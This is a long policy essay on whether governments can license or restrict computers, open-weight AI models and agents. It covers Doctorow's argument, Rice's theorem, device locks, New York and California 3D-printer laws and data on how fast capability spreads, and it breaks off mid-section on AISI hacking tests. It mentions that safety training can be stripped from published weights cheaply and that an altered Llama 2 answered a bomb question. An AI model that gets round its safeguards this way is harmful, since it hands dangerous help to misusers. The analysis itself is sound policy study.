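# The case against licensing and restricting general-purpose computing and AI agents

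## What would be restricted, and the case against it in outline

AI licensing would require companies or people to get government permission before building, releasing or using certain artificial intelligence systems. The idea reached a wide public in 2023, when Sam Altman, chief executive of ChatGPT maker OpenAI, called on the US Congress to create a licensing agency, according to Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers*. Related proposals would restrict the chips that AI runs on, the publication of finished models, or what autonomous AI programs may do. Opponents answer that the technology has spread too far to control, and that restrictions mainly burden people who would never misuse it and benefit large companies. Whether they are right depends largely on what a government would restrict, because a rule about chips can fail for different reasons than a rule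 about published software.

### Computers, models and agents

A general-purpose computer, such as a laptop, phone or data-centre server, can run any program, unlike a pocket calculator, which does one job. It can load an AI model like any other file. The model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that uses them to turn a request into an answer.

The weights come from training, in which a developer feeds the model enormous numbers of examples and an algorithm adjusts the weights each time the output is wrong. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the first and most computationally intensive stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. This processing power is usually called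 compute, and people measure it in chips or arithmetic operations.

Running a finished model costs far less than training one. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute had the Chinese model GLM-5.2 work through a simulated attack on a computer network, and estimated that a run of 100 million tokens (fragments of words) cost $46. Much of the dispute over control comes from this gap, because anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without paying to train it.

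An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the weights, so that anyone can download, run and modify it. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024) point out in *Open-Access AI* that this is less than open-source software usually offers, because the developer often withholds the training data. Without that data, outsiders can fine-tune the model, meaning train it a little further on new examples, but they cannot rebuild it from scratch. A hosted model stays on its developer's or a cloud company's servers, and users reach it over the internet.

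The difference matters most for safeguards, the measures that stop a model from helping with harmful tasks. The developer of a hosted model can watch for misuse, filter requests, ban users and withdraw the model. A published model keeps only the safeguards trained into its weights, and Nobel and colleagues say that a determined attacker can strip those out for less than $200. Harris (2023), in *How to Regulate Unsecured “Open-Source” AI*, describes a Berkeley student who installed an altered version of Meta's Llama 2 on a MacBook in 15 minutes. It answered a question about building a bomb from household materials, though not quite coherently.

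An AI agent is a model connected to tools and accounts so that it can carry out tasks by itself. The connecting software, often called a harness, passes instructions to the model and turns its output into actions. A good harness can make a modest model considerably more capable, so a rule that covers only the model may not address part of what makes an agent dangerous.

### Where a rule could bind

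There are six points of control, running roughly from the equipment on a user's desk, back through the making of a model, to its use:

1. The user's machine. A government could require computers to block certain programs, or require their owners to hold a permit for certain models.
2. Chips and data centres. It could limit who buys specialised chips, or oblige data centres to report customers whose use of compute passes a set amount.
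3. Training. A developer would need permission before starting a training run above a certain size.
4. Release of weights. A developer would need approval before publishing a model, and hosting sites would have to take down one that lacked it.
5. Access to hosted models. The government could decide who may use a model or which requests it must refuse. In June 2026 the United States barred non-citizens from two models made by the company Anthropic, as the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* describes.
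6. Agents. Rules could limit the tools and accounts that an agent may use, demand a means of shutting it off, or license the person who operates it.

The number of parties a government has to reach varies enormously across this list. Bengio and colleagues count at least 700 million people who use leading AI systems every week, while only a small number of companies can afford to train such a system. A government can enforce a rule on hosted access through a few firms with offices and bank accounts, but it has to enforce a rule on users' machines against everybody.

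### What a licence adds to ordinary law

Fraud and computer intrusion are crimes whatever tool the criminal uses. Ordinary law mostly applies after harm has occurred, when the person responsible can be punished or made to pay damages. Under licensing, the government decides beforehand whether to allow an activity. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) describes the strict form as approval regulation, in which the government grants a licence based wholly or partly on the results of required tests, as the US Food and Drug Administration does with medicines. A developer who releases a model without approval breaks the law even if nobody is harmed, and a developer who has approval can lose it.

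Restricting a technology in advance helps where punishment afterwards does little, because nobody can find the culprit, the damage is greater than any court could remedy, or the product cannot be recalled. Harris emphasizes the last case, calling the release of open weights "an irreversible imposition of risk upon society".

Restrictions also raise objections of principle, apart from their financial cost. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University and long-standing critics of licensing, describe two in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. Restrictions on release address expected harms rather than harms that have happened, and they burden the makers of a tool for what a few of its users might do. Kapoor and Narayanan do not reject all precaution on these grounds, but they ask for a stronger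 justification, and a still stronger one where a less restrictive remedy exists.

Advocates want licensing to uncover dangerous capabilities before release, block models that fail the tests, and limit how many people and organizations have the most dangerous ones. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, argues that mandatory reviews would be ineffective without a ban on models that fail them.

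The number of developers affected would depend on the proposal. In 2023 Microsoft wanted licensing to cover only "the small number of AI models that are very advanced", according to Axios' *Battle brewing over AI licensing* (2023). Harris suggested several triggers, any one of which could put a model in the higher-risk class. These included a training run of more than 10^26 operations, which few developers could afford, and a training cost above $100,000, which a great many could.

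### The argument premise by premise

*Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) is an early, concise statement of the sceptical case. The general case rests on five premises: the capability has spread or soon will, nobody can undo the spread, a rule binds only those who obey it, obeying is costly, and the cost burdens large firms least. These premises need separate treatment because evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

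Kapoor and Narayanan based their argument about the spread of capability on falling costs. They wrote that training an image classifier to a fixed standard became 44 times cheaper between 2012 and 2019. That figure comes from *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020), which measured compute, not money. The paper found that the number of operations needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, had halved about every 16 months. (AlexNet was trained for longer than necessary. Compared with a shorter run of nearly equal accuracy, the gain would have been 30 times.) Chips also became about 11 times cheaper over those years if they followed Moore's Law, the old rule of thumb for progress in computer hardware. Together, the two gains would have made training nearly 500 times cheaper, so the essay understated its own case.

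Its other example was Falcon, one of the most capable open models in mid-2023. Falcon's developers trained it on 384 Nvidia A100 chips in two months, or about 553,000 chip-hours. Kapoor and Narayanan put the cost at under $1 million. At the rental prices they quote, $1.44 to $4.10 per chip-hour, the cost would be $0.8 million to $2.3 million. Their estimate therefore holds only at a price near the bottom of the range, which they defend by noting that bulk buyers pay less. It also excludes salaries and failed experiments, but many organisations could still afford a few million dollars.

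These figures show that any *given* level of capability gets cheaper. The price of the best model available, however, has risen into the hundreds of millions. A licence that applies only to the current frontier could therefore cover just a few firms for years, while one that applies to a fixed capability, such as helping to design a pathogen, has to cover more developers every year. Suppose that such a capability first took 10^26 operations and that progress kept to the pace of the image classifiers (language models need not follow it). Seven years later it would take about 2 × 10^24, and a data centre that reported only the larger runs would not report it. This is why Kapoor and Narayanan expected enforcement to require increasingly intrusive surveillance and unprecedented international cooperation.

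Both sides agree that the spread cannot be undone, at least for published weights. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter signed by Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI, among others, opposes restricting open-weight models but accepts that developers cannot control weights after release. Bengio and colleagues agree, but add that removing a model from the main hosting sites still significantly hinders casual wrongdoers. Sceptics conclude that restricting a model already released is pointless, while Harris sees irreversibility as the reason to decide before release. These positions are compatible, because Harris's argument is about models that have not yet been released.

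The sceptics are most confident in their claim that a rule binds only those who obey it. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that malicious developers can ignore a licensing requirement and train models anyway. MacCarthy replies that opponents of gun control make the same argument, but governments still ban guns and public safety benefits. He also disputes the claim on the facts. Someone who wants a banned model has to download it from a site such as Hugging Face, the main public library of AI models, or run it on rented servers, and American law can reach both. It cannot reach a copy on a foreign server, and MacCarthy concedes that jurisdiction is the real difficulty and proposes cooperating with China. The sceptics' claim therefore holds for people who already have the model and a machine to run it on, but much less well for those who still need someone else's service.

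People who obey a restriction lose legitimate uses too, because the same capability serves good and bad ends. A model that finds flaws in software is useful to both attackers and defenders. Schneier (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, argues that blocking this capability hampers security research and so gives attackers an advantage, since they will use whatever unrestricted model they can find. The size of this loss is an empirical question, and it differs a lot between a rule that delays a release by a month and one that forbids it.

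Kapoor and Narayanan argued that licensing would leave only a handful of companies able to build the best models. Besides high prices, they feared that if thousands of applications ran on one model, a single flaw would expose them all, and that if every employer screened applicants with the same tool, all of them might reject the same person. A few developers would also decide what a chatbot may say to millions of people, and would have more influence over the next round of policymaking. Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, also warned that licensing would concentrate power. Some supporters of licensing saw the problem too. Senator Richard Blumenthal told Axios that developers with fewer resources could comply, but did not say how.

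Opponents of licensing argue both that nobody can enforce a licence and that it would shut competitors out. These claims are consistent if the people who ignore the rule are not the ones who would have competed. A hostile intelligence service would train its model anyway, while a university laboratory would apply for permission and wait. But the claims still partly conflict. Harris said in 2023 that very few malicious groups could train a capable model themselves and that most depended on what legitimate developers published. A licence that kept law-abiding developers from publishing would then also cut off much of the supply to criminals, so the more licensing harms open competition, the less plausible it is that it does nothing about misuse.

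### Three claims in one phrase

"The genie is out of the bottle" can mean that a particular capability is already public, that the next one soon will be, or that no control can slow the spread of either. Schneier, a security researcher, treats these three claims as one.

He has some evidence that the capability is already public. He reports that a Czech company, Aisle, used a smaller model and a better harness to reproduce the software flaws found by Anthropic's restricted Mythos model. Where a capability is already public, restricting the original model does little to hinder attackers and deprives everyone else of a good deal. But this has to be shown for each capability. In AISI's tests in mid-2026, the best open-weight models matched hosted models released four to seven months earlier, which did not include the strongest hosted models of that spring.

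Others also predict that the next capability will follow, including developers who restrict their own models. In the *Wired* article *‘Dangerous’ AI Models Are Coming No Matter What* (2026), Logan Graham of Anthropic says that the world should prepare for Mythos-level abilities to be widely available in "6, 12, 24 months". His forecast implies that the capability will not be widely available for some months, and a restriction could be effective during that time.

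Schneier makes the much stronger claim that no control can slow the spread. He calls export controls, limited access, blocked queries, mandatory kill switches and research pauses "all futile" because most controls stop at national borders, most do not affect models running on people's own machines, and development continues worldwide. These reasons show that controls are incomplete, but not that incomplete controls fail to delay the spread. His complaint that restrictions keep good models from defenders also assumes that restrictions do keep models from some people.

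Kapoor and Narayanan conceded in 2023 that a licence for the most powerful models would "at most, buy a few years of time". By 2026, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they had cut this to a few months because open-weight models now followed the frontier closely. They added that, if models were tested properly before release, defenders could use those months to get a head start. They disagree with advocates of licensing about how much those months are worth and how much power a government would need to secure them.

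## Why a general-purpose computer is hard to restrict

A government would need the most power to control what people run on their own machines. The best-known argument that it cannot do this predates today's AI. In *The Coming War on General Computation*, the novelist and digital-rights campaigner Cory Doctorow (2011) told a hackers' congress that governments and industries would soon want a computer that runs every program except the ones that frighten them, and that nobody knows how to make one.

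### The wheel and the hands-free phone

Doctorow says lawmakers who are not engineers often write good technical rules because they rely on rules of thumb. They ask whether a rule will work and whether it will disturb much else. Nobody would regulate wheels to stop bank robbery, even though robbers escape in cars, because nobody can make a wheel that works for everyone except robbers. People may disagree about whether banning hands-free phones in cars is wise, but a car without one is still a car. Complicated products with a specific purpose can usually lose a feature and stay useful.

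Doctorow thinks a computer is like a wheel, in that a manufacturer can't remove one use and keep most of the others. Lawmakers regard each program as a feature that the manufacturer could leave out, because a computer looks more complicated than a car. A computer has no separate part for spreadsheets, only a processor that carries out a small set of simple instructions, such as adding or comparing two numbers. A spreadsheet is one of endlessly many ways to arrange those instructions, and a processor without the ones it needs would be useless for nearly everything else.

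Companies sell computers that perform only approved tasks, and call them appliances. According to Doctorow, such a device is a complete computer with extra software that stops the owner from installing programs, seeing which programs are running or stopping them. His main example is Sony, which put hidden software on 6 million music CDs. The software installed itself on customers' PCs, blocked attempts to read the music files and made the operating system conceal it. Software that restricts a computer's owner has to resist the owner's attempts to find and remove it, as malicious software does.

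### How one rule led to the next

Doctorow's history of copy protection explains why he expected such restrictions to grow. Early software publishers put deliberate defects on their disks, or made customers plug in a special device or look up a word in a bulky manual. These measures left paying customers without working backups but didn't stop pirates, because one skilled programmer could remove the check and share the altered program.

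Publishers then turned to encryption, selling a locked file with a player program that would open it only under certain conditions. But the player needs the key and runs on the customer's machine, so the publisher had to prevent customers from finding the key or saving the unlocked file. Some customers would manage it anyway, so the publisher also had to stop them from sharing the file, explaining their method or publishing the key. Technology could not do all this. The WIPO Copyright Treaty of 1996 led to laws that made it illegal to extract the keys, tell others how or host the results. Copying kept getting easier, and Doctorow compares lawmakers to the woman in the nursery rhyme who swallows a spider to catch a fly.

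The history is better evidence that restrictions multiply than that they achieve nothing. Doctorow considers copy protection a failure because people kept copying, and he says that bans on programs will be "wholly ineffective as a means of prevention and remedy", though he grants that some future programs will alarm even him. But a publisher can profit from a lock that deters most customers from copying. How much enforcement reduced file-sharing is a question for the history of those campaigns.

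*Not a war on computing*, an early reply to Doctorow from EFF-Austin, a Texas digital-rights group he once directed, argued that the war would not happen. It predicted that storage and heavy processing would move from people's desks to the cloud, and with AI this has largely happened. The strongest models run on their developers' servers, where a government can regulate them without restricting anyone's laptop. Doctorow's argument matters most for open-weight models, which do run on laptops.

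### Universality and Rice's theorem

Doctorow later called the generality of computers "an iron law of nature" in *Dead canary in the coalmine*. The mathematics supports a narrower claim. In 1936 Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a table of rules. He proved that one such machine can imitate any other if its tape holds a description of that machine. This property is called universality. Given enough memory, any universal machine can do any computation that another can, though perhaps much more slowly. A machine needs very little to be universal. The formulas in a modern spreadsheet are enough, so even a computer that ran only spreadsheets could in principle run any program.

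A manufacturer might instead leave the banned program's ingredients in place and add a filter that inspects each program before it runs. Rice's theorem, which the American mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, limits what this filter can do. If a property depends only on what a program computes, not on how it is written, and some programs have it while others lack it, then no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property.

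The proof relies on Turing's halting problem. Suppose a program H could always tell whether a given program, run on a given input, eventually stops. Someone could then write a program D that takes any program and uses H to check whether that program stops when run on its own text. D then runs forever if H outputs yes and stops if H outputs no. When D runs on its own text, H's output about D is wrong either way, so H cannot exist.

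Next, suppose a filter F could always recognise programs that unlock a certain film. Let B be one that does. To find out whether some program P stops on an input X, write a new program that first runs P on X, throws away the result and then does what B does. If P stops, the new program goes on to unlock the film. If P never stops, it never gets that far, and unlocks nothing. The filter's verdict on the new program would therefore reveal whether P stops. Since no algorithm can always reveal that, F cannot exist either. (For a property that a program running forever does have, the same argument works on the opposite property.)

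The theorem has less force against practical restrictions than it may seem to have:

- It concerns machines with unlimited memory. A real computer has finitely many states, so an observer could in principle watch until it stopped or repeated itself. This is little comfort to a regulator, because the number of possible states of a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory has about 41 billion digits.
- It rules out only a perfect filter. Antivirus programs make mistakes in both directions, and people still find them worth having. A cautious filter could also reject every program that it cannot prove harmless, at the cost of rejecting many harmless ones.
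- It is about predicting behaviour. An operating system can let an unknown program start and then refuse it access to the camera or the network.
- It does not apply to a list of approved programs. The computer checks only whether a program carries a valid digital signature, a mathematical proof that the holder of a secret key approved it.

Companies can build computers that run only signed programs, and they have sold a great many. The holder of the signing key, not the computer's owner, then decides which programs it may run. But if an approved program can run other programs, as a web browser does, unapproved programs can still run inside it.

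### Applying this to AI

Most of a language model's operations multiply numbers from large tables and add up the results. Scientists use the same arithmetic to simulate weather and molecules. Video games use it to rotate and project three-dimensional objects, so a graphics chip that could not do this arithmetic could not draw them.

A manufacturer could try to recognise the pattern of a particular computation instead. Nvidia did this in 2021, when cryptocurrency miners were buying up the cards it wanted to sell to gamers. It designed its RTX 3060 card to run at about half speed when it detected Ethereum mining. Within weeks, Nvidia accidentally lifted the limit in a test version of its own software, and in 2022 miners' software recovered full speed on the restricted cards. The limit did slow some miners for a while, but it had to recognise only one fixed algorithm, which is much easier than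 what an AI filter would have to do.

A model's weights are a better target for restriction than the arithmetic it uses. A computer could catch exact copies by calculating a short fingerprint of each file and refusing to open any on a banned list. But people routinely store weights with fewer digits so that a model fits on a small machine, which changes the fingerprint. The filter would then have to determine whether two models are similar, or whether an unfamiliar one is dangerous. Rice's theorem does not make danger impossible to determine, since a model that reads and writes a limited amount of text always finishes. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^500 possible requests of 100 tokens each, which is too many to test, and somebody would still have to decide which answers were harmful.

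Such a filter would also have to resist removal by the computer's owner, who could install a different operating system. To prevent that, the computer would have to block unapproved systems. Somebody would find a way around that check, and the government would need to ban the tool that did it. This would repeat Doctorow's sequence on machines that people use for work and private correspondence.

### Machines that already restrict their owners

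Games consoles are the clearest evidence that locks can work. A console's processor is much like a PC's. When the console starts, code that the manufacturer fixed permanently in the chip checks the signature of the next piece of software, which checks the one after it, and so on up to the game. As Doctorow says, the restriction comes from keys and software. Sony at first let owners install the Linux operating system on the PlayStation 3, and the US Air Force built a supercomputer from more than 1,700 of the consoles. In 2010 Sony removed this option with a software update.

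These locks have lasted for different lengths of time. The PlayStation 3's held for about four years, until hackers showed that a mistake in Sony's signatures exposed the secret key. The lock on Nintendo's Switch held for about one year, until researchers published a flaw in its fixed code that no update could repair in consoles already sold. Owners still needed some skill to get around the lock, and they risked losing access to online play.

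Apple applies the same method to the iPhone. Its reviewers approve each app, and in most countries its store is the only ordinary way to get one. The phone rejects any software Apple has not signed, so Apple does not need a perfect filter. Its mistakes hurt developers whose harmless apps it refuses and customers who buy the bad ones it misses. Doctorow was right that the restricted device is a full computer under somebody else's control, but too confident that such control must fail. It can hold for years against most users, which is often all a company needs. A government trying to keep a dangerous model from a few determined people would need control that works on them too, and would have to deal with all the unlocked PCs that people already own.

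Remote attestation lets a distant server check what software a computer has loaded. As the computer starts, a security chip records a fingerprint of each piece of software that loads. It can then sign this record with a key that the owner cannot extract and send it to the server. A bank, for example, can then refuse to deal with a phone whose operating system someone has altered. The owner can still run any software, but loses access to the service. Attestation could help a company that hosts a model check who is connecting and with what software. It cannot restrict an open-weight model on a disconnected laptop, because that model runs without a server.

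Attestation and signed start-up have legitimate uses, especially against malware that hides beneath the operating system. Doctorow worries about who controls the signing keys. In 2011 he reported that human-rights activists feared repressive governments might use the new PC start-up system to allow only operating systems with built-in surveillance. Most PCs still let their owners turn the signature check off.

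### Google's check on Android developers

Android phones have long allowed sideloading, which means installing apps from outside the official store. Google is now making this harder. From 30 September 2026, apps from participating stores in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand must come from developers who have verified their identity with Google (Keverenge, 2026, *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here*). The rule applies to certified devices, which ship with Google's services. F-Droid, an independent app catalogue, puts these at over 95 percent of Android devices outside China (cited in The Hacker News, 2026).

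The worldwide rollout of Android developer verification starts in January 2027 with seven app distributors and will extend over several months to every source of apps, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *Android developer verification will reach every install source*. Google says that registered apps already make up over 99 percent of Android installs, and that registering one takes less than ten minutes. Students and hobbyists can skip the fee and the identity check if they share an app with no more than 50 devices. Experienced users will still be able to install unregistered apps through what Google calls an advanced flow, which includes a 24-hour wait, according to Bonggolto (2026) in *Android's sideloading freedom is about to get a lot more complicated worldwide*.

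Google's *Android developer verification* says the purpose is to stop criminals from releasing harmful apps anonymously. The campaign Keep Android Open objects that developers must show government identification, accept Google's terms and list all their current and future apps. It also says the change "irrevocably blocks" owners' right to run the software they choose. That is an exaggeration, at least for owners willing to wait a day, because they can use the advanced flow. The objection to losing anonymity is stronger, because a developer who wants a wide audience and has good reason to hide from a government cannot use the hobbyist exemption.

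Google checks who wrote a program, which lets it avoid judging the program itself. A registered developer may therefore offer an app that runs an open-weight model. But once most phones check with Google before installing anything, a government that wants to keep an app off those phones can approach a single company.

### Age signals from the operating system

California's AB 1043 puts a duty on operating systems themselves. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in October 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Enacts Google-Backed Law for App Stores to Verify Age* (2025). From 2027, whoever sets up a device must enter the user's age, and the system then tells apps whether the user is under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or an adult. The system doesn't share the user's name or birth date with apps, and it doesn't block any programs.

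Such a law is hard to apply to an operating system that anyone may alter, because a user can remove the signal. In August 2026 both chambers of the legislature passed a second bill, AB 1856, with no votes against. The text in LegiScan's *California AB1856* (2026) excludes anyone who distributes an operating system under terms that let people copy, redistribute and modify it, as most versions of Linux do. In response, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, dropped its opposition to this bill, but it still considers the 2025 law a threat to anonymity and privacy. The exclusion spares volunteer developers, but it would also leave teenagers who can install Linux outside the system, which may not matter much if few do. The same gap in a rule against dangerous AI models would matter far more, because the people the rule most needed to stop would be the most likely to exploit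 it.

### Printers that refuse to print guns

Doctorow predicted in 2011 that 3D printers would provoke demands of this kind. New York's governor signed the first such law in May 2026. *Firearm prevention technology requirements for three-dimensional printers* (New York State Senate, 2026) requires printers to check every design with a detection algorithm and refuse those that would produce a gun or an illegal gun part. The rule also covers machines that carve objects from solid material.

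Supporters of these laws are responding to a real increase in privately made guns. Federal authorities received reports of about 1,600 such guns recovered in crimes in 2017 and close to 27,500 in 2023, according to *It's not going to work* (Lieb, 2026), though these counts do not show how many were printed. Everytown, which campaigns for gun control, describes in *Leading the Way* 27 finished or nearly finished printed guns in the bedroom of an 18-year-old in San Jose. Lieb found that even supporters of the laws disagree about whether detection can work. A company that sells software for comparing shapes told him that the technology is ready, but the head of the Association of 3D Printing, which backs the legislation, expects criminals to alter their designs or print elsewhere.

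The instructions for an ordinary hobby printer are a finite list of movements, so software can calculate the finished shape from them, and Rice's theorem is no obstacle. The difficulty is determining an object's purpose from its shape. An EFF spokesperson told Lieb that an S-shaped wall hanger can resemble the part that turns a semi-automatic weapon into a machine gun. A user can also disguise a gun part. Fabbaloo's *New York's New 3D Printing Legislation Raises Questions About Feasibility* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of a part attached to a model elephant, which the user cuts away after printing. A stricter filter catches more disguised parts but also blocks more harmless objects, such as wall hangers.

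New York's law also comes close to licensing the machine. New York State Senate's *Three-dimensional printers* (2026) allows the sale of an unrestricted printer only to a buyer who holds both a state gunsmith licence and a federal firearms licence, and only after the attorney general has approved the purchase in writing. EFF adds that the required software could let manufacturers lock customers in and collect their data, and that the same legislation makes it a misdemeanour to distribute certain gun files. The legislation thus combines a rule about printers with a rule about information, much as in Doctorow's account of copy protection.

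A draft of California's version, AB 2047, would similarly have made it a crime for owners to disable the blocking software, according to Tom's Hardware's *California Assembly passes 3D printer bill*. EFF argued that this would in effect outlaw independent open-source software for printers. The final text, in GovBuddy's *AB 2047* (2026), omits that crime. Newsom signed the bill on 26 September 2026.

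Neither state's requirements for printers have taken effect. New York has to convene a working group, receive its advice, write rules and then wait a year, so its sales ban is unlikely to begin before 2029. The ban will not begin while the working group considers blocking technologically infeasible. California will wait for ASTM International, a private standards body, to publish a standard showing that blocking is feasible. The state then has up to two years to issue guidance, and the ban follows a year later. If no standard exists by July 2029, officials may stop checking for one.

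Stevenson (2026), in *California Enacts 3D Printing Law With Standards Requirement*, considers the law dead, arguing that reliable detection is impossible and that ASTM will therefore never publish a standard. That does not quite follow, because a standard can specify an acceptable error rate. Still, both legislatures voted for a restriction before anyone had shown it would work, and both gave officials a way out if it does not.

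### The right to compute

Some opponents of restriction want to make such laws harder to pass. The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) requires state restrictions on owning or using computational resources for lawful purposes to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest" if they infringe rights to property and expression. American courts call this test strict scrutiny and reserve it mainly for laws that burden fundamental rights. The act defines computational resources broadly, including hardware, software, cryptography and machine learning.

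The Act still allows regulation. Its list of compelling interests includes preventing fraud, protecting people from harmful deepfakes and dealing with nuisances from data centres. Operators that use AI to control critical infrastructure must have a risk management policy. The state can also punish misuse, because the Act includes the words "for lawful purposes". Requiring a state licence to run an open-weight model at home would be harder to defend, because it would restrict people who had done nothing wrong, and the state would have to show that no milder measure could achieve the same end.

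New Hampshire legislators considered a similar bill in 2026. ALEC Action's *Support for New Hampshire HB 1124, Relative to the Right to Compute* said that the bill would make New Hampshire the second state, after Montana, to recognise the right. Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026) records that it did not become law. Montana's Act is an ordinary statute, so a later legislature can repeal it. It binds only the state and its local governments, so it does not restrain Google's rules for Android phones or any licence that Congress might create.

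## How AI capability spreads, and how fast

Controls on people's own machines would be unnecessary if dangerous models never reached them. How soon such models arrive depends on how capabilities spread from the few companies that first develop them. They can spread through published research, better algorithms, cheaper hardware, employees who change jobs, distillation, theft and the release of weights. A rule that blocks one of these channels often leaves the others open, so the case against restrictions is strongest if several channels are each enough to spread a capability on their own.

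### The channels

AI researchers have long published their methods. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), most of whose authors worked at Google, described the transformer, and any competitor could use it. Nearly all current language models are based on that design. Leading companies now publish much less. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) left out the model's size, training data and compute. But competitors can see what a product does even if they don't know how it works. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that reasoned at length before answering, and kept its training method secret. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a similar model, R1, with a paper explaining how to train one by giving it problems with checkable answers and reinforcing the reasoning that leads to correct ones.

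Better algorithms reduce the compute that a given result requires. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. That is twice as fast as for the image classifiers that Hernandez and Brown studied. Small developers may have gained less than this suggests. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) traced most of the improvement it could explain to changes that help mainly in large training runs.

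Chips have improved more slowly. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu (2022), in *Trends in GPU Price-Performance*, found that the computing speed per dollar of graphics chips used in machine learning doubled about every two years.

Employees who change companies take with them knowledge that nobody writes down, such as which experiments failed. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021, and California, where both companies are based, does not enforce most noncompete agreements. Chinese developers may depend less on such moves. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) found that more than half of DeepSeek's researchers had never left China to study or work.

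In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The weaker model learns from good answers without having to discover how to produce them. DeepSeek improved six smaller models this way, using about 800,000 examples prepared with the help of R1. Because the method needs only text, the stronger model can be a hosted one whose weights no outsider has seen.

A thief who copies a model's weights gets its capability without any training. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) gives the size of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 as 2.8 trillion parameters. At half a byte each, they would take up 1.4 terabytes and fit on a pocket-sized drive. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them for anyone to download. Thieves also take designs. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google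 engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI supercomputers. An intelligence service that stole weights would probably keep them to itself, so theft can spread a capability without adding a public model.

When a developer releases a model's weights, everyone gets the model at once, and it can be useful even to someone who has no chips, data or engineers. Research papers, algorithms, experienced staff and distillation also spread capability, but they mainly help organisations that already have these resources.

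### How fast a fixed capability gets cheaper

Suppose that training a model with a certain capability costs X today, and that this cost falls by a factor of g every year. After t years it will be X divided by g^t. Setting this equal to a smaller sum Y and solving for t gives the time until someone with a budget of Y can afford it:

t = ln(X/Y) / ln(g)

If X is $100 million, Y is $1 million and g is 4, then t is 4.61 divided by 1.39, or about 3.3 years. Only the ratio of the two sums matters, so a fall from $1 billion to $10 million takes just as long. Each further tenfold reduction takes 1.7 years.

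A g of 4 is close to what the published trends imply. Better algorithms halve the compute needed every eight months, which is a factor of 2.8 a year, and chips double in value for money every two years, which is a factor of 1.4 a year. The product is 4.0. Given the plausible range that Ho and colleagues reported for algorithms, the wait could be from 2.3 to 4.9 years.

The cost of using a model falls faster. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance had fallen by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, partly because of competition between sellers. At that rate, a task that costs $100 to run would cost $1 in two to three years. Better algorithms accounted for a factor of about 3 a year. If they improved training by the same factor, g would be 4.2, and the $1 million developer would wait 3.2 years.

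Open-weight models have followed the best hosted ones within months. By the formula, at a g of 4, matching a $100 million model four months later would still cost $63 million. The companies that catch up this quickly are therefore rich, and everyone else catches up because these companies give their models away. If they stopped, a small developer would have to wait years for training to become affordable, unless it could get the capability through another channel.

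### The general lag

Researchers measure how far an open-weight model lags by finding the first hosted model that scored at least as high. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) puts the average lag at four months since January 2026, using an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many tests. Epoch had estimated three months in October 2025, so the gap on this index had grown slightly.

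*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the newest figures, using a different index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 reached the same score. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when it came out on 1 December. Earlier releases were in a similar range. Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind.

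The lag depends on when it is measured. No better open-weight model had appeared by 3 December, so the leading one was 93 days behind, although it had not changed. The lag at release is therefore the shortest that could be measured for that model. A hosted model that scored slightly higher than Fable 5.1 still had no open equivalent. Raschka also points out that companies may reach a score privately before they release anything, so a capability may exist for longer before outsiders can download it.

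It is less clear whether the lag is shrinking. In June 2026 Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, extended the trend on Artificial Analysis's main index and found that the gap would close on 3 December. He didn't believe this, and when he repeated the exercise on 18 separate benchmarks, the average gap was almost flat, at just under five months. On 3 December, Raschka measured a lag of about three months. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) gives as a reason for such disagreements that every benchmark belongs to a particular era, so one fixed set shouldn't be used to judge all past models. Once the best models score near the maximum on a test, weaker models can match their scores while remaining well behind on harder work.

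### AISI's tests of hacking ability

A general index may be a poor measure of a particular danger. In July 2026 AISI published its first analysis of how far open-weight models trail hosted ones in hacking. It compared two leading Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with earlier hosted models.

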